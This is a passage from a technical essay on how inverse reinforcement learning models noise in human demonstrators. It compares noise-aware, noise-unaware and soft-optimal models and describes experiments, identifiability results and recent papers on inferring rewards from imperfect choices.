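They compared this model with one that has a constant lapse rate on four datasets. For 48 mice choosing between two sources of reward, the switching model fitted significantly better. In a learning and memory task with 91 people, the average improvement was small and not statistically significant, though the fit improved substantially for 34 of them. The results were similar in two other human datasets, from tasks with two steps per trial. Some people's lapses seem to come in runs, but most people's may not.

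In the learning and memory task, the fitted model put people in the attentive state 91% of the time. Both models that Li and colleagues compared include random lapses, so the comparison can show whether lapses cluster but not whether they exist. The estimate is also specific to a laboratory task whose many similar trials may make people's attention wander more than a decision about a house or a medical treatment would.

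Expecting no errors is more reasonable when lapses of attention cluster. Suppose a walker is inattentive 9% of the time, acts at random while inattentive, and otherwise never errs. If the lapses are independent, the walker falls on 13% of ledge crossings. If each lapse lasts for a whole crossing, the walker falls on 8%, and never after being attentive at the fork, so the noise-unaware forecast is correct whenever the walker is attentive enough to make it. On a longer walk, attention could fail along the way, and the forecast would again be too optimistic.

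Practice should help people foresee lapses only if they can recognise past ones. In pointing experiments, people see every miss. In the decision trees, the payoffs changed on each attempt and chance determined part of the result, so a poor first choice could easily look like bad luck. Higher stakes may keep people attentive or encourage them to think ahead, but the trees never paid more than £20, and participants gave up £2.50 or more on average without noticing. The results don't show how the same people would plan if a mistake could cost them their savings.

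## Testing which model fits and choosing one

A researcher who can collect demonstrations can test the three models on the people whose preferences the researcher wants to learn. This involves working out what kind of randomness their behaviour contains, observing them in tasks where the researcher controls the rewards, and checking which model best predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

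### Sorting out the randomness

A bad move on the ledge may reflect a taste the researcher doesn't know about, an error of judgement, a slip of the foot or a lapse of attention. Softmax can describe both tastes and errors of judgement, but varying the time limit can help separate them. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) estimated β for each of 30 people at several time limits, and found that each doubling of the time raised β by about the same amount. Extra time should reduce errors of judgement but not tastes, so a walker who steps off just as often after a minute's thought probably has a reason for doing so.

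To find slips, the researcher can ask people to name each move before making it. Someone who names the right move but makes the wrong one has slipped, and the researcher should count the slip among the chance events in P(s′|s,a).

Lapses are easiest to see when mistakes have very bad consequences. With β = 1, softmax almost never selects an action that is worse by 100. If people choosing between two such actions still pick the worse one on 5% of steps, they are probably acting at random about 10% of the time. Naming moves aloud may keep people unusually attentive, so it is better to measure lapses in separate trials where they don't do this.

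### A path with cheap mistakes

In the main test, the researcher pays people by a fixed rule and separately varies the penalty for a mistake on the risky route and the number of equally good ways to follow the safe one. The original ledge could also distinguish the models, but slowly. Suppose the walker is noise-aware with β = 1, and the researcher sees only the choice at the fork on each trip, with a penalty for falling of 4 on half the trips and 100 on the other half. On average, it would take about 300 trips for the data to favour the noise-aware model by 20 to 1 over a noise-unaware model with its own best-fitting β.

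A longer route with milder mistakes is a much more efficient test. In one example, the path has ten steps that cost 1 each, and a wrong move costs an extra 1.3 but doesn't end the walk. The road takes 11 steps and has no wrong moves. The table gives the probability of taking the path when β = 1, and includes the default-policy variant and a walker who foresees errors whose probability doesn't depend on the stakes.

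| Walker | Wrong move costs 1.3 | Wrong move costs 1.3, road has two lanes | Wrong move costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-unaware | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Noise-aware | 14% | 14% | 73% |
| Soft-optimal | 97% | 1% | 73% |
| Default-policy variant | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Acts randomly 10% of the time and foresees it | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The reasons are the same as at the cliff edge, but telling the walkers apart now takes about 15 trips, compared with 300 on the ledge. Only the walker who foresees random actions switches from the path to the road as the penalty for mistakes grows.

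These percentages depend on β, so the researcher should first estimate it from single choices, where the three main models agree. If two options differ by one point and people pick the better one 62% of the time, β is 0.5 per point. Doubling every cost then restores the softmax figures in the table.

The researcher can also vary people's reliability by giving them plenty of time at the fork and announcing a tight time limit for every move after it. People who foresee their errors should be less willing to take a path where mistakes do little harm. The same limit should apply on the road, so that a dislike of hurrying doesn't distort the result.

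The researcher also needs to rule out some other explanations. A wider road may simply look safer on a screen, which they can check by drawing a second lane that nobody can enter. A dislike of losses is less of a worry. It can't explain on its own why someone avoids the path when the penalty for a mistake is 100, because a person who doesn't expect to make mistakes has no reason to expect a loss.

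### Comparing predictions

The researcher should fit β separately for each model. On the original ledge, the noise-aware walker with β = 1 takes the ledge 60% of the time, and the noise-unaware model with β = 0.39 predicts the same rate. A good fit to the choices at one fork is therefore no evidence for either model. But when the penalty for the drop is 100, the noise-unaware model with β = 0.39 still predicts 60%, while the noise-aware walker takes the ledge 73% of the time. The researcher should therefore fit each model in some conditions and score it in others by the average log probability it gave to the walker's choices.

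The comparison should also include a model that chooses at random, because the best of the three may still predict poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan tested predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The reward was known, so the models didn't have to infer it. The soft-optimal form of Boltzmann rationality predicted people's moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchen layouts. A model trained to imitate other players did far better, and so did Laidlaw and Dragan's own policy-based model.

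Players often made the same bad move each time they returned to the same situation. A researcher can check for such habits by testing whether people who made a wrong move at one point on the path are more likely to repeat it there on the next trip. If they are, a hundred trips by one person contain much less information than one trip each by a hundred people, and the researcher should score the models on people whose trips were not used to fit them.

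A model can score higher for a reason other than the expected one. In a simulation by Laidlaw and Dragan, artificial people walked around an obstacle to pick apples, and some chose their direction at random every time. The policy-based model still predicted these inconsistent walkers better than Boltzmann rationality did, because they never turned back halfway and Boltzmann rationality always assigned some probability to their doing so. Scoring the choice of direction separately from the moves after it helps avoid this confusion.

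### A forecast with its own β

People may foresee some of their errors without foreseeing all of them. One can represent this by giving the forecast its own inverse temperature, β_f:

Q_f(s,a) = R(s,a) + sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × V_f(s′)

V_f(s) = sum over a of π_f(a|s) × Q_f(s,a),

where π_f is the softmax of Q_f with inverse temperature β_f. The demonstrator's actual choices follow the softmax of the same Q_f, but with inverse temperature β. If β_f is infinite, the average becomes a "max" and the demonstrator is noise-unaware. If β_f = β, the demonstrator is noise-aware.

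On the ten-step path with small penalties for mistakes, a walker with β = 1 takes the path 14% of the time if β_f = 1, 53% if β_f = 2 and 73% if β_f is infinite. The researcher can estimate both β and β_f from the same trips. A wrong move on this path doesn't change what comes next, so the rate of wrong moves depends only on β and should be 21% if β = 1. Once β is known, the researcher can estimate β_f from how often the walker chooses the path at the fork.

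β_f can also be lower than β. The participants in *Do People Plan?* chose well at the second step but picked their first move as if the second would be random, which corresponds to a high β and a β_f near zero. Researchers should fit β_f separately for each person, since a group of noise-aware and noise-unaware people could look, on average, like a group of people with a partial forecast.

This model doesn't include the soft-optimal demonstrator, but one can add it by including a fraction w of the entropy bonus in V_f. Setting w = 1 and β_f = β then gives the soft-optimal model. One can estimate w from the second lane on the road. In tasks with no last step, the equations can have several solutions, as they did for the gardener.

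The β_f model is built for this purpose, but related models have been published. The Naive agent in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* also forecasts incorrectly, but it is wrong about its discounting rather than its noise. The paper implements its agents as short programs, and a programmer could add β_f by passing a different noise parameter to the later choices the agent imagines.

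Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, come closer. They build on earlier work by Ortega and Braun that gives each decision in a sequence its own β. They aim to describe players who reason about other players and assume the others reason less well, so β shrinks from one level of reasoning to the next. Each later decision also carries a penalty for departing from a default, so the demonstrator belongs with the default-policy variant and would not reduce to the noise-aware model even if every β were equal.

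### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of these tests require the researcher to know the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a researcher cannot infer both the reward and the model of error from ordinary behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

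A walker who always takes the ledge may be a good planner who wants to reach the goal. The walker may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want to avoid the goal but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. More observations don't help distinguish these explanations, because they all predict exactly the same behaviour, and each can be extended to fit whatever the walker does in new environments.

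Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The fixed routine with no reward is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how they tend to err, which can't come from observation. They also note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and so must share such assumptions already.

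Researchers can get some of these assumptions from tasks with a known reward. If a participant wants the points, the reward function is fixed and their behaviour is evidence about how they plan. The researcher then assumes that the participant plans in the same way when the reward is unknown. This assumption is reasonable for similar tasks but riskier for different ones. For example, someone who doesn't allow for their own future errors when a mistake costs a few pence may do so before crossing a real ledge.

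Observing demonstrators in several environments can help identify the reward when the researcher already has a model of the planner. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study soft-optimal demonstrators whose β is known. In a single environment, potential shaping leaves the value of every state undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that observing demonstrators with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. But if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

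This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Cao and colleagues assume a planner and infer only the reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows that no reward function fits both environments, so a researcher with ordinary demonstrations can reject a model on that basis. Suppose a walker takes the original ledge on 81% of trips when one lane of the road is closed and on 21% when both are open. With β = 1, the noise-unaware model implies that the ledge is better by 1.44 in the first case and worse by 1.33 in the second, so no single cost for the road fits both. The soft-optimal model fits both with a cost of 4. Someone could still defend the noise-unaware model by saying that the walker enjoys wide roads, and only an assumption about what walkers want can rule that out.

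### Calibrating β for each kind of evidence

A β estimated from one kind of behaviour may not suit another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared demonstrations with other feedback, such as choices between two complete trajectories. They asked seven people to give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions in a grid. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. The estimated β worked better than the common default of β = 1 for demonstrations, which the controls made difficult, and no worse for comparisons, which people found easy. Seven people are too few to establish typical values of β, but the study suggests that calibration is practical.

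Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose a person once picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Under the true reward function, this choice has a probability of 27% if the observer assumes β = 1, but only 0.7% if the observer assumes β = 5. An observer who overestimates β can therefore reject the true reward function because of a single mistake. Setting β too low mostly leaves the observer less certain, though it can also lead an algorithm to ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

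Fitting β can't fully correct a mistaken forecast. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases and modelled their demonstrations as soft-optimal. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people but not with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A noise-unaware person is also optimistic, but about their own later choices. For optimists, the best β also varied more across reward functions. This suggests that a model is probably wrong if it needs a different β for each known reward. A stable β is weaker evidence that the model is right, because some extremely short-sighted people had a stable β and the inferred rewards were still poor.

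### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods estimate more about the demonstrator than β, but they usually assume how the demonstrator forecasts their own future choices. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators are soft-optimal. Each demonstrator has their own β and their own bias, which is a departure from the shared reward function. The method estimates the reward function, the βs and the biases together, and gives more weight to demonstrators with a higher β.

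Each demonstrator's choices depend only on β times the sum of the shared reward and that demonstrator's bias. A researcher could therefore change the shared reward, adjust every bias to compensate, and predict the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only one that maximises the likelihood. Choosing among these rewards requires a further assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed, such as a preference for small biases.

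In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply a similar approach to language models playing games of up to five rounds. The players balance their own earnings against a partner's, inequality and the environment. The value formula has a "max" for later rounds, so the simulated player is noise-unaware. They add discounting, a tendency to repeat the last action, a chance of looking only one step ahead and a lapse rate. For each game, they run 400 scenarios once and another 100 ten times each, and the repeated runs help to separate lapses from ordinary noise. They fix the overall size of the preference weights to be able to estimate β.

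The full model predicted new choices better than simpler versions or a model of optimal planning did. But none of its parameters lets a player foresee its own errors. A player that did foresee them would give less weight to rewards that depend on several later moves, which would probably appear in the fitted model as discounting or a failure to look ahead. Adding β_f would be a way to test whether players foresee their errors.

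Other work assumes less about the noise. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers attitudes to risk from choices between two options. One version uses an unknown β, while a more general one assumes only that people pick their preferred option more than half the time. This assumption is attractive for single choices because it doesn't require softmax. In a task with several steps, the researcher would still need to know how people value later choices.

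### When testing isn't possible

A researcher who can't run these tests can infer the reward under each model and check whether the differences affect what they plan to do. If a robot would carry the walker along the ledge under all three inferred rewards, the researcher doesn't need to choose a model. If the robot's actions would differ, the researcher can average over several values of β_f and w so that the inferred reward reflects uncertainty about the model.

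It may also be possible to ask people to compare two finished walks instead of demonstrating one. A comparison is a single choice, so the three models agree. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that comparisons are also more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy, even if β is the same for both. Demonstrations are more informative when people are reliable, but then the choice between the three models usually matters less.
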